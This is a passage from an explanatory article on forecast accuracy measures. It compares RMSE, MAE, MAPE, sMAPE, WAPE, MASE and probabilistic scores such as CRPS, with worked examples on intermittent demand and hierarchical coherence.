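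Chai and Draxler favour RMSE because model errors are often normal, and the standard deviation then describes the whole distribution of errors. They add that squares are easier to differentiate when fitting a model, and that RMSE separates models better because it emphasises the worst conditions. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who assumes normal errors can also estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the MAE by 1.25. The ocean-forecasting abstract recommends this for real-time work, where some observations may be faulty. With about 90 errors, the standard error of the estimate is about 10% of the MAE. When the errors are normal, the estimate needs about 14% more data than the RMSE for the same precision. Chai and Draxler do not claim that RMSE is superior in general, and they recommend reporting several measures.

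Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura returned to the subject in 2017 in Eos, a magazine for earth scientists. They predicted monthly rainfall at South American weather stations from neighbouring stations and found that stations with similar MAEs had quite different RMSEs. They concluded that RMSE "erratically" overestimates the average error, and that climate models are more accurate than the RMSEs published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggest. This holds only for readers who take an RMSE to be the average size of the errors. Reporting a different measure does not make a model more accurate. One practical advantage of squared error is that analysts can split MSE into meaningful parts. *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* (Robeson and Willmott, 2023) splits MAE into bias, proportionality error and unsystematic error.

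Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, regards the dispute as a false dichotomy and settles it with probability theory. Given some data, the likelihood of a model is the probability, or probability density, that it assigns to those data. If the errors are independent and normal with a fixed standard deviation σ,

log-likelihood = constant − Σe² / (2σ²)

so the model with the lowest MSE is the most likely one. If they follow a Laplace distribution with a fixed scale b,

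log-likelihood = constant − Σ|e| / b

and the most likely model is the one with the lowest MAE. Methods A and B from the start of this section have sums of squares of 16 and 36 and sums of absolute errors of 8 and 6. The evidence therefore favours A if errors are normal and B if they are Laplace, because a miss of 6 is much less surprising under a Laplace distribution.

Hodson criticizes both sides. He thinks Chai and Draxler were wrong to say that MAE suits uniformly distributed errors. With such errors, the likelihood depends only on the largest one, so neither measure identifies the most likely model. He agrees with Willmott and his colleagues that MAE is less sensitive to outliers but says better alternatives exist. He is also wary of reporting both measures and leaving the choice to the reader, and would weight them by how well each distribution fits the errors. In his field, hydrology,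 the errors of models that predict river flow from rainfall often fit neither distribution. He suggests transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms, or building a likelihood that matches the errors.

His rule is compatible with Gneiting's advice to choose the measure that suits the requested summary, because the two address different problems. If the errors are symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so both measures favor the same forecast, and the shape of the distribution determines which measure gives the more precise estimate. In a large normal sample, the variance of the median is about 57% higher than that of the mean. In a large Laplace sample, the variance of the mean is twice that of the median. If the errors are skewed, the forecaster first has to know whether the user needs the mean or the median.

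### Distance from a perfect forecast

Diebold and Shin make a case for absolute error that does not begin with any penalty for individual misses. They start from the cumulative distribution of the errors, F(x), which is the probability that the error is x or less. A perfect forecaster's errors are all zero, so the perfect F is a step: 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards. They measure a real forecaster's accuracy by the total area between F and this step, and prove that

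area = ∫ F(x) dx (below zero) + ∫ [1 − F(x)] dx (above zero) = E|e|

This is because an error of 6 adds its probability to the gap between F and 1 at every point from 0 to 6, which adds 6 times its probability to the area. For method B, taking its misses as positive, F is 0.75 between 0 and 6 and 1 after that, so the area is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is its MAE. For method A, F is 0 until 2, and the area is 2.

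Squared error weights the same area by 2|x| at each point, so a gap at 6 counts three times as much as a gap at 2. The weighted areas are the MSEs, 9 for B and 4 for A. Diebold and Shin see little reason for this weighting except mathematical convenience, and conclude that forecasters should pay more attention to MAE and to forecasts of the median.

The theorem is correct, but it favors MAE because of the choice to measure unweighted area. A manager who can absorb a shortfall of 2 from stock but loses a customer at 6 has a practical reason to weight large errors more heavily. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Diebold and Shin show that squaring the gap before adding it up gives E|e| minus half the average distance between two independent errors. By that criterion B scores 0.375 and A scores 2, a much wider margin than under MAE. Any ordinary penalty that rises with the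 size of the error corresponds to some weighting of the same gap, so choosing such a penalty means choosing a weighting.

### Combining forecasts under either measure

Forecasters often take a weighted average of several forecasts and choose the weights that would have given the lowest past error. For MSE a formula gives the best weights, but for MAE a computer has to search for them. Chan and Pauwels (2023), in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, conclude that the two sets of weights are the same under these conditions:

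- The weights add up to one.
- The errors of the combined forecast are independent from one period to the next.
- The errors have finite average absolute size.
- The sample is large.

The first condition keeps a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased. Without it, MAE and MSE can weight bias and spread differently, as they did for the method that was always about 0.9 too low.

Chan and Pauwels state that they need no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but this is too general. If the two methods in Davydenko and Fildes's pair have independent errors, the best weights under MSE are one half each, because both errors have a variance of 3. These weights give an expected absolute error of 0.913. Putting 0.63 on the heavy-tailed method and 0.37 on the one with normal errors lowers it to 0.888, so the best weights under MSE and MAE differ even though all four conditions hold.

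The two sets of weights coincide if changing the weights alters only the spread of the combined error, not its shape. MAE is then a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so minimising one minimises the other. Unbiased errors have this property if they are jointly normal, as do errors from a multivariate t-distribution. Chan and Pauwels simulated five forecasts with multivariate t errors and another five with skewed errors, and in both cases the weights converged as the sample grew. Since the first simulation satisfied this condition, it could not have shown a case where the weights differ.

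They also tried both methods on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, using four respondents who answered consistently between 1999 and 2018. They estimated the weights on the first half of the data, updated them each quarter and tested the combined one-year-ahead forecasts on the second half.

| Indicator | Weights chosen by | Test MSE | Test MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | MSE | 0.691 | 0.667 |
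| Inflation | MAE | 0.707 | 0.705 |
| Growth | MSE | 1.404 | 1.013 |
| Growth | MAE | 1.023 | 0.842 |
| Unemployment | MSE | 0.528 | 0.582 |
| Unemployment | MAE | 0.675 | 0.679 |

For growth, the weights chosen by MAE did better on both measures, with a 27% lower MSE. Growth was also the series with outliers, because forecasters had badly missed the 2008 financial crisis. For inflation and unemployment, the weights chosen by MSE did better on both measures. Each comparison rests on roughly 34 test forecasts and a single crisis, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. It does show that choosing weights by one measure doesn't always give the lowest test error on that measure.

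### How far MAE resists outliers

Chan and Pauwels attribute the growth result to the robustness of MAE, an idea with a long history. Hodson recounts that the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors are best when errors are normal, but let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often worked better in practice because real observations include outliers.

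Absolute error is robust to outliers when used to fit a forecast, but much less so when used to score one. The forecast that minimizes the MAE is the median, and the median of 1, 2 and 9 stays at 2 if the 9 becomes 90. The MAE of a forecast of 2, however, rises from 2.67 to 29.67, because every error contributes its full size to the average. Suppose 99 errors have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, perhaps because of a typing mistake. That one error raises the MAE from 1 to 1.99 and the RMSE from 1 to about 10. The median absolute error stays at 1, but it would also be 1 if 49 of the 100 errors were enormous.

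Davydenko and Fildes therefore decline to call MAE robust. Absolute errors cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so their distribution usually has a long right tail, which makes the sample average an imprecise estimate of the true average. In their example, the method with heavy-tailed errors needs about 2.6 times as many errors as the method with normal errors for its MAE to have the same relative precision.

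Chai and Draxler suggest discarding outliers that are several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors. That makes sense for typing mistakes, but a real surge in demand is part of what the forecaster was supposed to predict. Routinely trimming a fixed share of errors from each end also biases the average downward, because the largest absolute errors are much farther from it than the smallest ones. Davydenko and Fildes mention trimming methods that treat the two ends differently, which can make the estimate more precise without adding much bias.

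## Series with many zeros, and forecasts that must add up

Spare parts, industrial supplies and slow-selling groceries can go weeks without a sale. Forecasters call demand intermittent when many periods have zero sales. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, so if more than half of the periods are zero, the best forecast under MAE is zero, no matter how much customers buy in the other periods. A warehouse that ordered according to that forecast would never stock the product.

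### When a forecast of zero has the lowest MAE

Let μ be the mean of the series and P(0) the probability of a period without sales. A forecast of zero misses by whatever customers buy, so its expected absolute error is μ. Now suppose that μ is below 1 and the forecaster reports μ itself. At the mean, over-forecasts and under-forecasts balance, so the expected absolute error is twice the expected over-forecast. The forecast is too high only in periods without sales, and then by exactly μ. Hence

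E|Y − μ| = 2 × μ × P(0)

Always forecasting the mean gives an expected MAE 2 × P(0) times that of always forecasting zero. If 90% of periods are zero, a forecaster who knows the true mean and always forecasts it has an expected MAE 1.8 times as high as one who always forecasts zero.

If customers buy single items independently at a steady rate, sales per period follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no sales in a period is e^(−μ), where μ is mean sales per period. This probability exceeds one half when μ is below ln 2, or about 0.69.

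| Mean sales per day | Days without a sale | MAE, forecast of zero | MAE, forecast of the mean | MSE, forecast of zero | MSE, forecast of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 41% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.90 |

Forecasting the mean μ always gives a lower expected squared error than forecasting zero, but only by μ². For a product that sells once in ten days, forecasting zero raises the expected MSE by 10%, and in a short test the zero forecast can easily score better by chance.

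The result also depends on the length of the period. A product that sells 0.5 units a day on average has a daily median of zero, but its weekly sales have a mean of 3.5 and a median of 3. A company that orders weekly can avoid much of the problem by measuring errors on weekly totals.

### Three years of lubricant sales

Suppose a company sells a lubricant in large containers, and its monthly sales over three years are as follows:

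- Year 1: 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0
- Year 2: 6, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0
- Year 3: 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0

The first two years serve as history and the third as the test. Customers bought 22 containers in the 24 months of history, an average of 0.92 a month, but 17 of those months had no sales, so the median is zero.

| Months in year 3 | Sales | Absolute error of 0 | Absolute error of 0.92 | Squared error of 0 | Squared error of 0.92 |
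|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 9 | 4.34 |
| Average over 12 months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The zero forecast has the lower MAE and the historical mean has the lower MSE. The mean was a poor forecast for year 3, since it implied sales of 11 containers and customers bought 6. But a more accurate estimate of the mean would still have had a higher MAE than zero. For any constant forecast f between 0 and 1, the MAE in year 3 is 0.5 + f/3, which increases with f. Someone who knew in advance that sales would average 0.5 a month, and forecast that, would have had an MAE of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the zero forecast.

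### Larger tests

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated intermittent series in which a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units. They also found that forecasting zero gave the lowest MASE, which is the MAE divided by the naive forecast's MAE on the historical data, at every length of history from 24 to 200 periods. They note that a business following this forecast would persistently run out of stock. From the process they used, the expected absolute error works out at 1.5 for a forecast of zero and 2.1 for a forecast of the true mean, 1.5. The expected squared error is 8.7 for zero and 6.45 for the mean.

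Real data give similar results. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) reports that forecasting zero gave the lowest MAE on three of five collections of intermittent series. The paper leaves the zero forecast out of its rankings and treats point accuracy as a secondary check, but MAE still favours whichever remaining methods forecast closest to zero.

*fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods on 5,000 series of Royal Air Force spare parts, in which 90% of the months are zero. One method used a normal distribution, whose median equals its mean. It tied for second on squared error, but its scaled absolute error was 70% higher than the leading methods'. That is close to the 80% the formula above predicts for a correct forecast of the mean.

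Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, conclude that the measure is at fault. They assume that Croston's method should rank first, exponential smoothing second and always forecasting zero last. Exponential smoothing is a weighted average of past values in which recent values count more. Croston's method smooths the sizes of the sales and the gaps between them separately, then divides size by gap, so sales of 5 units every 3.3 months give a forecast of about 1.5 a month. In simulations of 100,000 periods, MSE reproduced the assumed ranking, but MAE did not for some types of demand. They propose comparing each forecast with the underlying mean of the series instead of the actual sales, and the resulting measures all reproduced the assumed ranking.

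The test used by Prestwich and colleagues is partly circular, because a measure passes only if it agrees with a ranking they assumed. They admit that other researchers may reject that ranking. MSE also failed in further experiments, which they motivate by the streaks of sales in industrial data. But if sales come in streaks, exponential smoothing may predict better than Croston's method, because it lowers its forecast as soon as sales stop. The underlying mean is unknown for real data, so they suggest estimating it, for instance with a moving average that uses both earlier and later observations. The score then depends on how the evaluator estimates the mean.

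Ranking methods by absolute error can also lead a company to the wrong stock levels. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 methods for a company that supplies spare parts under contract. They ranked the methods by scaled absolute error on total demand over six months, then fed each method's forecasts into the same ordering rule and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as a success only if every part was available. The rankings by error and by success rate had a correlation of −0.555 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26). The methods with the lowest errors tended to forecast too low or about right, while Croston's method and its relatives forecast too high and so kept more stock. The success rate does not include the cost of holding that stock, so the result does not show that over-forecasting is better in general. Demand in the study was also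 sparse, and Chin and colleagues cite earlier work on smoother retail sales that found a weak positive link between accuracy and stock performance.

### Why the M5 competition used squared errors

The M5 competition of 2020 asked entrants to forecast daily unit sales at Walmart. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, or 30,490 series, and totals by store, state, department and category brought the number of series to 42,840. The previous competition, M4, had used a scaled absolute error (MASE) as one of its measures. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that they switched to its squared-error counterpart, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), because many of the series contain long runs of zeros. Absolute errors would have given better scores to forecasts close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales.

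Squared error also suited the format of the entries. Teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 product-store series, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for the other levels. Adding up forecasts of the mean gives a forecast of the total's mean, but this generally does not hold for the median.

Whole-number forecasts score poorly on squared error. Rounding a mean of 0.4 down to zero, for example, adds 0.16 to the expected squared error. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that the second-placed team submitted only whole numbers and beat a simple exponential smoothing benchmark on just 6.7% of the series by MSE. The team still did well on the overall score, which included the aggregated series, where rounding errors can cancel.

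### Why medians do not add up

Forecasts for a hierarchy, such as products within stores within states, are coherent if the lower-level forecasts add up to the higher-level ones. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2024) call coherence desirable in their review of methods for achieving it. It is useful in practice because a distribution centre and the stores it supplies should not plan for different totals. Reconciliation methods adjust separately made forecasts so that they add up.

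The mean of a total always equals the sum of the means, however the parts are related, but the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians. In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, Kolassa considers two products whose sales each follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The two medians add up to 3.356, but the median of total sales depends on how the two products' sales are related.

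| Sales of the two products | Correlation | Sum of the medians | Median of the total | Mean of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 4 |
| Positively correlated | 0.784 | 3.356 | 3.420 | 4 |
| Negatively correlated | −0.655 | 3.356 | 3.828 | 4 |

Each product's median lies 0.322 below its mean because a few very high values pull the mean up. When sales are independent, a high value for one product usually coincides with an ordinary value for the other, so the total is less skewed and its median lies closer to 4. Negative correlation strengthens this effect because high sales of one product tend to offset low sales of the other, while positive correlation weakens it. If the two products always sold the same amount, the total would be twice the sales of either one, and the medians would add up exactly.

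Using the sum of the medians to forecast the total can raise the error only slightly. If the products are independent, forecasting 3.356 for the total instead of 3.672 raises the expected absolute error by 1.4%, from 1.541 to 1.562. The increase can be much larger with intermittent demand. Suppose a shop sells thirty products, each with independent Poisson sales averaging 0.5 a day. The median for every product is zero, but the median of total sales is 15. A forecast of zero for the total has an expected absolute error of 15, compared with about 3.1 for a forecast of 15. Forecasting 0.5 for each product gives the right total, but it raises the expected MAE at the product level from 0.50 to 0.61. No coherent set of forecasts has the lowest expected MAE at both levels here.

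### Should coherent forecasts be judged by MAE?

In *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts*, Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes (2023) give practical recommendations for evaluating hierarchical forecasts that consider the units of the series, intermittency, the forecast horizon, the need for several test periods and the use of one set of forecasts for several decisions. They require the forecasts to be coherent, and according to Kolassa, one of their recommendations supports absolute-error measures such as MASE.

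Kolassa finds most of their arguments convincing but objects to requiring coherent forecasts and then ranking methods by MAE. The forecasts that minimise MAE are medians, and medians usually do not add up, so the two requirements conflict. He compares this to requiring 95% quantiles, the levels that demand exceeds one day in twenty, to add up. Few people would expect a region's quantile to equal the sum of its stores' quantiles, because the stores seldom all have an exceptional day at once. He recommends RMSE for coherent forecasts. Anyone who wants to use MAE should first decide whether a low MAE or coherence matters more.

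His argument is sound, though he goes too far in saying that squared error and its close relatives are the only measures whose best forecasts are coherent. Any Bregman function has its lowest expected value at the mean, so its best forecasts add up as well. Setting φ(y) = y log y, for example, gives

S(f, y) = y log(y/f) − y + f

which is half the Poisson deviance that statisticians use when fitting models to counts. It works when y is zero, provided that the forecast is positive.

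Kolassa allows MAE if the predictive distributions are symmetric, because the median of each series then equals its mean. The same must hold for the total. Suppose two products sell (11, 11), (10, 9) or (9, 10) units, each with probability one third. Each product sells 9, 10 or 11 with equal probability, so both distributions are symmetric with a median of 10. But the total is 22, 19 or 19, so its median is 19, while the product medians add up to 20. The medians do add up if the series are symmetric and independent, or jointly normal with any correlations. This is often a reasonable approximation for total sales of a region or a large department. It fails for daily sales of one product in one store, where the counts are low and skewed.

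### Scoring the whole distribution

Another way to avoid a misleading forecast of zero is to ask forecasters for probabilities instead of a single number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecaster's cumulative distribution F with the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. A lower score is better, and the true distribution has the lowest expected score. If the forecaster puts all the probability on a single number f, the squared gap is 1 everywhere between f and y, so the CRPS equals |y − f|. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out this link for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where it put errors of point forecasts and scores for whole distributions on the same scale.

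For the lubricant, suppose the forecast for every month of year 3 is simply the distribution of the previous 24 months: zero with probability 17/24, one and two with probability 2/24 each, and three, six and seven with probability 1/24 each. In a month without sales, the score is

(7² + 5² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 1²) / 24² = 0.17

The distribution's score is 0.58 in a month with one sale and 1.92 in the month with three. Its average over year 3 is 0.42, which is better than the 0.50 for a forecast of zero and the 0.81 for a forecast of the mean. The distribution does a little worse than the forecast of zero in the eight months without sales but much better in the other four.

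An evaluator who cares about stock can instead score forecasts of a high quantile. The p-quantile is the level that demand y stays at or below with probability p. A forecast q of that level has a quantile score of 2(1 − p)(q − y) if it is too high and 2p(y − q) if it is too low. At p = 0.5 this is the absolute error. At p = 0.9 a shortfall is penalized nine times as heavily as an excess of the same size. The 90% quantile of the lubricant's history is 3. Forecasting 3 scores 0.50 in year 3, while forecasting zero scores 0.90. The CRPS is the average of the quantile scores over all values of p.

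High quantiles can distinguish methods that score the same at the median. On the RAF spare parts data, seven of the eleven methods Damato and colleagues tested had the same score at the 50% level, presumably because nearly all their median forecasts were zero. At the 99.5% level, those seven scored between 0.209 and 0.241, and an eighth method, which nearly matched them at the median, scored 0.364. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, compared models on more than 40,000 series and scored only quantiles from 50% upwards, because the lower ones are generally zero.

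Simple distributions do well in these tests. At the lowest level of the M5 data, Kolassa found that forecasting with each series' own past quantiles was competitive with the top 50 entries in M5's quantile-forecasting contest. Their average score was 0.312, compared with 0.360 for a Poisson distribution. They did badly on the aggregated series, and one of the organisers' standard time-series benchmarks appeared to beat them even at the lowest level, perhaps because it tracked changes over time.

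Scores for high quantiles need long test periods, because the outcomes that matter most are rare. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, drew 100,000 test sets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the correct forecast with one that assumed 0.85. With four observations per set, the correct forecast had the better average score at the 99% level, but the wrong one won on 91% of the sets, because its lower quantile gave it a smaller loss whenever no extreme value occurred. With 100 observations per set, the wrong forecast won on 37%. Counting wins has a similar weakness to MAE on sparse demand, since it can favour a forecast that is slightly better most of the time but occasionally much worse. On the M5 data, the Poisson distribution ranked first by wins at the 99.5% level, while the negative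 binomial, a count distribution with a longer upper tail, ranked first by average scaled score. Corani and colleagues trust the average, partly because earlier research also favours the negative binomial for intermittent demand.

Distributions also offer a way out of the dispute over coherence. Kolassa proposes forecasting the joint distribution of all the series in a hierarchy, so that the distribution of the total follows from the distributions of its parts. A planner can then read off a median, mean or high quantile at each level, and the medians need not add up. To judge such forecasts he suggests measures such as the energy score,

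E‖X − y‖ − ½ × E‖X − X′‖

where X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, y is the vector of outcomes and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. For a single series this equals the CRPS. The more familiar log score, which penalises forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, can favour an incoherent forecast over the correct one. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) avoids it for that reason and uses the energy score for the whole hierarchy and the CRPS for each level. It adds RMSSE so that the comparison is fair to reconciliation methods that aim at the mean.

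In their *fable.intermittent* tests, Damato, Zambon and colleagues reconciled forecast distributions for 118 pasta products, the four brands they belong to and total sales. The best method lowered the average score at the 50% level from 0.421 to 0.413 but raised it at the 99.5% level from 0.052 to 0.057. A standard method that assumes normal distributions scored 0.510 at the 50% level.

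## Putting series of different size on one scale

As with the bicycle shop's inner tubes, the largest series tends to dominate an MAE averaged over series of different sizes. Suppose a company sells about 10,000 units a month of one product and about 10 of another, and compares two forecasting methods.

| Method | MAE, large product | MAE, small product | Pooled MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 | 252.5 |
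| B | 510 | 1 | 255.5 |

A has the lower pooled MAE because its advantage of 10 units on the large product outweighs B's advantage of 4 on the small one. In percentage terms, B's error is only 2% higher on the large product and 80% lower on the small one. Which method has the lower pooled MAE also depends on the unit the company counts in. If the small product comes in cases of 12 and the company counts single items instead of cases, the errors on it become 60 for A and 12 for B, and B now has the lower pooled MAE, at 261 against 280 for A.

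Squaring makes the imbalance worse. The small product supplies about 1% of A's total absolute error but only 0.01% of its total squared error. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a case from the 1982 M-competition, which compared methods on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings.

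Weighting by size is sometimes what the user wants. If every unit costs the same to store and earns the same when sold, a miss of 10 units matters equally for either product, and pooled MAE reflects the total loss. Hewamalage and colleagues consider scale-free measures unnecessary when the series have meaningful scales, as retail sales often do, but advise measuring the errors in whatever the business cares about. If the large product sells for $1 and the small one for $500, A's errors are worth $500 and $2,500 a month and B's are worth $510 and $500, so B is better. Pooling in the original units is wrong when the series have no common unit, such as tonnes and degrees, or when the user wants a method that works well on most series.

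The usual solution is to divide each error by a quantity in the same units that is not zero or close to it. If the divisor is known before the outcome, dividing by it doesn't change the best forecast for that series, which is the median for absolute errors and the mean for squared errors. If the divisor depends on the outcome or the forecast, the best forecast can change.

### MAPE and its pull towards low forecasts

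Mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual value in the same period:

MAPE = (100/N) × Σ |y − f| / |y|

Percentage errors are easy to explain and work reasonably well for products with high, steady sales, but they only make sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. Forecasting 12°C when the temperature is 10°C is an error of 20%, but the same forecast is 7.2% too high in Fahrenheit. In seasonal series, percentage errors make misses at the peaks look small. A miss of 100 units is 10% of December sales of 1,000 but 100% of February sales of 100.

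When the actual value is zero, the percentage error is infinite, or undefined if the forecast is also zero. Some software omits those periods. Hewamalage and colleagues object that this treats accuracy in periods without sales as unimportant, and that the result no longer corresponds to any recognised summary of the distribution.

Values close to zero cause a less visible problem. Davydenko and Fildes studied 6,882 monthly sales figures for 412 products from a consumer goods manufacturer, comparing the software's forecasts with the versions that staff had adjusted by hand. Across all the forecasts that staff changed, the adjustments raised MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the median absolute percentage error from 25.0% to 20.0%. With 2% of the percentage errors trimmed, the adjustments raised MAPE only from 34.5% to 37.2%. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore came from a few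 very large percentage errors, which often arise because sales were low.

MAPE also rewards forecasts that are too low, even when no value is near zero. The expected absolute percentage error of a forecast f is E(|Y − f| / Y). Raising f by a small amount d adds d/Y to the error if the outcome Y is below f and subtracts d/Y if it is above. Each outcome therefore has a weight of 1/Y, so an outcome of 10 counts five times as much as an outcome of 50. The best forecast has equal total weight on either side. If all values between 10 and 50 are equally likely, this means

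∫ dy/y (from 10 to f) = ∫ dy/y (from f to 50)

ln(f/10) = ln(50/f)

f = √(10 × 50) ≈ 22.4

The mean and median are both 30.

| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 | 38.2% | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 44.1% | 10.0 | 0 |

Davydenko and Fildes take this example from Kolassa and Schütz's *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE* (2007). A company that chose its forecasts by MAPE would plan for about 25% less than average demand, even though the distribution is symmetric. The effect can be larger with skewed data. In the earlier example, where outcomes of 1, 2 and 9 are equally likely, the best forecast under MAPE is 1, half the median.

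The same bias makes MAPE systematically select methods whose predictions are too low, as Tofallis (2015) explains in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*. Tofallis proposes using the logarithm of forecast divided by actual instead. The forecast that minimizes the average of the squared logarithms is the geometric mean, which for outcomes between 10 and 50 is 27.5, closer to 30 but still below it.

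### Symmetric MAPE

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (1/N) × Σ 200 × |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

Symmetric MAPE was a response to the fact that MAPE changes when the actual and forecast values are swapped. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the percentage error is 33%, but if the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, it is 50%. Symmetric MAPE gives 40% in both cases.

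Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) has a slight asymmetry in the opposite direction to MAPE's, penalising a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have a percentage error of 10%, but their sMAPEs are 10.5% and 9.5%. For outcomes spread evenly between 10 and 50, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is about 30.5, slightly above the midpoint of 30, while the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is well below it.

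The two kinds of symmetry have confused specialists. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Anne Koehler described MAPE's asymmetry the wrong way round. They said that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily, probably because they were thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. But they had defined error as actual minus forecast, which makes that error negative. Hyndman doubts that arguments about symmetry are useful, because whether it matters depends on the problem.

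Hyndman also found that published definitions of sMAPE differ. J. Scott Armstrong's 1985 version divides by y + f without absolute values, and the 2000 M3-competition paper repeats it. If the actual value is 5 and the forecast is −4, Armstrong's version gives 1,800%, while the formula above gives 200%. If the actual value is 4 and the forecast is −5, Armstrong's version gives −1,800%. The versions agree when all the data and forecasts are positive, but some M3 forecasts were negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 sMAPE results with any of the definitions.

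The formula above never exceeds 200%, which limits the influence of outliers. But if the actual value is zero, every nonzero forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 1,000, and a forecast of zero makes the measure undefined. A version proposed in 2017 replaces |y| + |f| with the larger of |y| + |f| + 0.1 and 0.6. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no single minimum suits both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that never exceeds 1.

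Forecasters were still proposing fixes to MAPE in 2025, when the practitioners' journal Foresight ran a special feature on it. Slawek Smyl proposed a "Sparse-Proof MAPE" for series with many zeros. In a commentary, Kolassa called for simulations to find out which kinds of forecasts score well on different error measures.

### WAPE, or the MAD/mean ratio

Weighted absolute percentage error adds up the errors before dividing:

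WAPE = Σ |y − f| / Σ |y|

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of periods turns this into the MAE divided by the mean of the actual values, so it is also called the MAD/mean ratio. Kolassa and Schütz explain that it is a weighted average of percentage errors. For positive data,

Σ |y − f| / Σ y = Σ (y / Σ y) × (|y − f| / y)

A month with sales of 1,000 therefore counts ten times as much as a month with sales of 100, which cancels the extra weight that MAPE gives to low values. They say this weighting avoids bias in method selection and suits inventory decisions and series with zeros.

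On a single series, every method has the same divisor, so WAPE ranks methods exactly as MAE does. It avoids the bias of MAPE but still rewards forecasting the median. Always forecasting zero gives a WAPE of 100% on any non-negative series with some sales. For the lubricant in the previous section, that is better than forecasting the historical mean, which gives 161%.

The bias can also return when the test period is short. With only one month of test data, each series' WAPE equals its absolute percentage error, so averaging WAPE over many series again rewards low forecasts.

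WAPE works best when the level of a series is stable. Suppose two products each sell 100 units in January, and the forecasts for both miss by 10. The test period runs from January to June. One product continues to sell 100 units a month, while sales of the other fall to 20 a month from February. The January miss adds 1.7 percentage points to the first product's WAPE and 5 points to the second's, only because the second product's later sales were lower. One unusually large sale in the test period has the opposite effect, since it enlarges the divisor and so reduces what a miss of a given size adds in any month. WAPE is undefined if a product sells nothing during the test period, which is not unusual for slow-moving items over a short horizon.

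The name can also refer to a different calculation. Some studies of machine-learning forecasters use normalised deviation, which divides the sum of absolute errors across all series by the sum of all actual values. For the two products at the start of this section, it is 505/10,010 = 5.04% for method A and 511/10,010 = 5.10% for method B. Since both methods have the same divisor, they rank the same as under pooled MAE, and the large product still dominates. Normalised deviation is useful for comparing results between datasets, but it doesn't give small series more influence.

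### MASE and RMSSE

Mean absolute scaled error divides a method's MAE by the average error that one-step naive forecasts would have made in the historical data. For a history of T observations,

q = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t − 1)|

MASE = MAE / q

For seasonal data, q uses the seasonal naive forecast instead. If m is the number of periods in a season, such as 12 for monthly data, then

q = (1/(T − m)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)|

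Root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the squared-error counterpart:

RMSSE = √(MSE / average squared naive error in the history)

A MASE below 1 means that the forecasts had a smaller average absolute error than the naive forecasts had on the historical data. Because q depends on changes and not on levels, MASE works with negative values and is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The divisor is fixed before the test period begins, so minimising MASE for a series still means forecasting its median.

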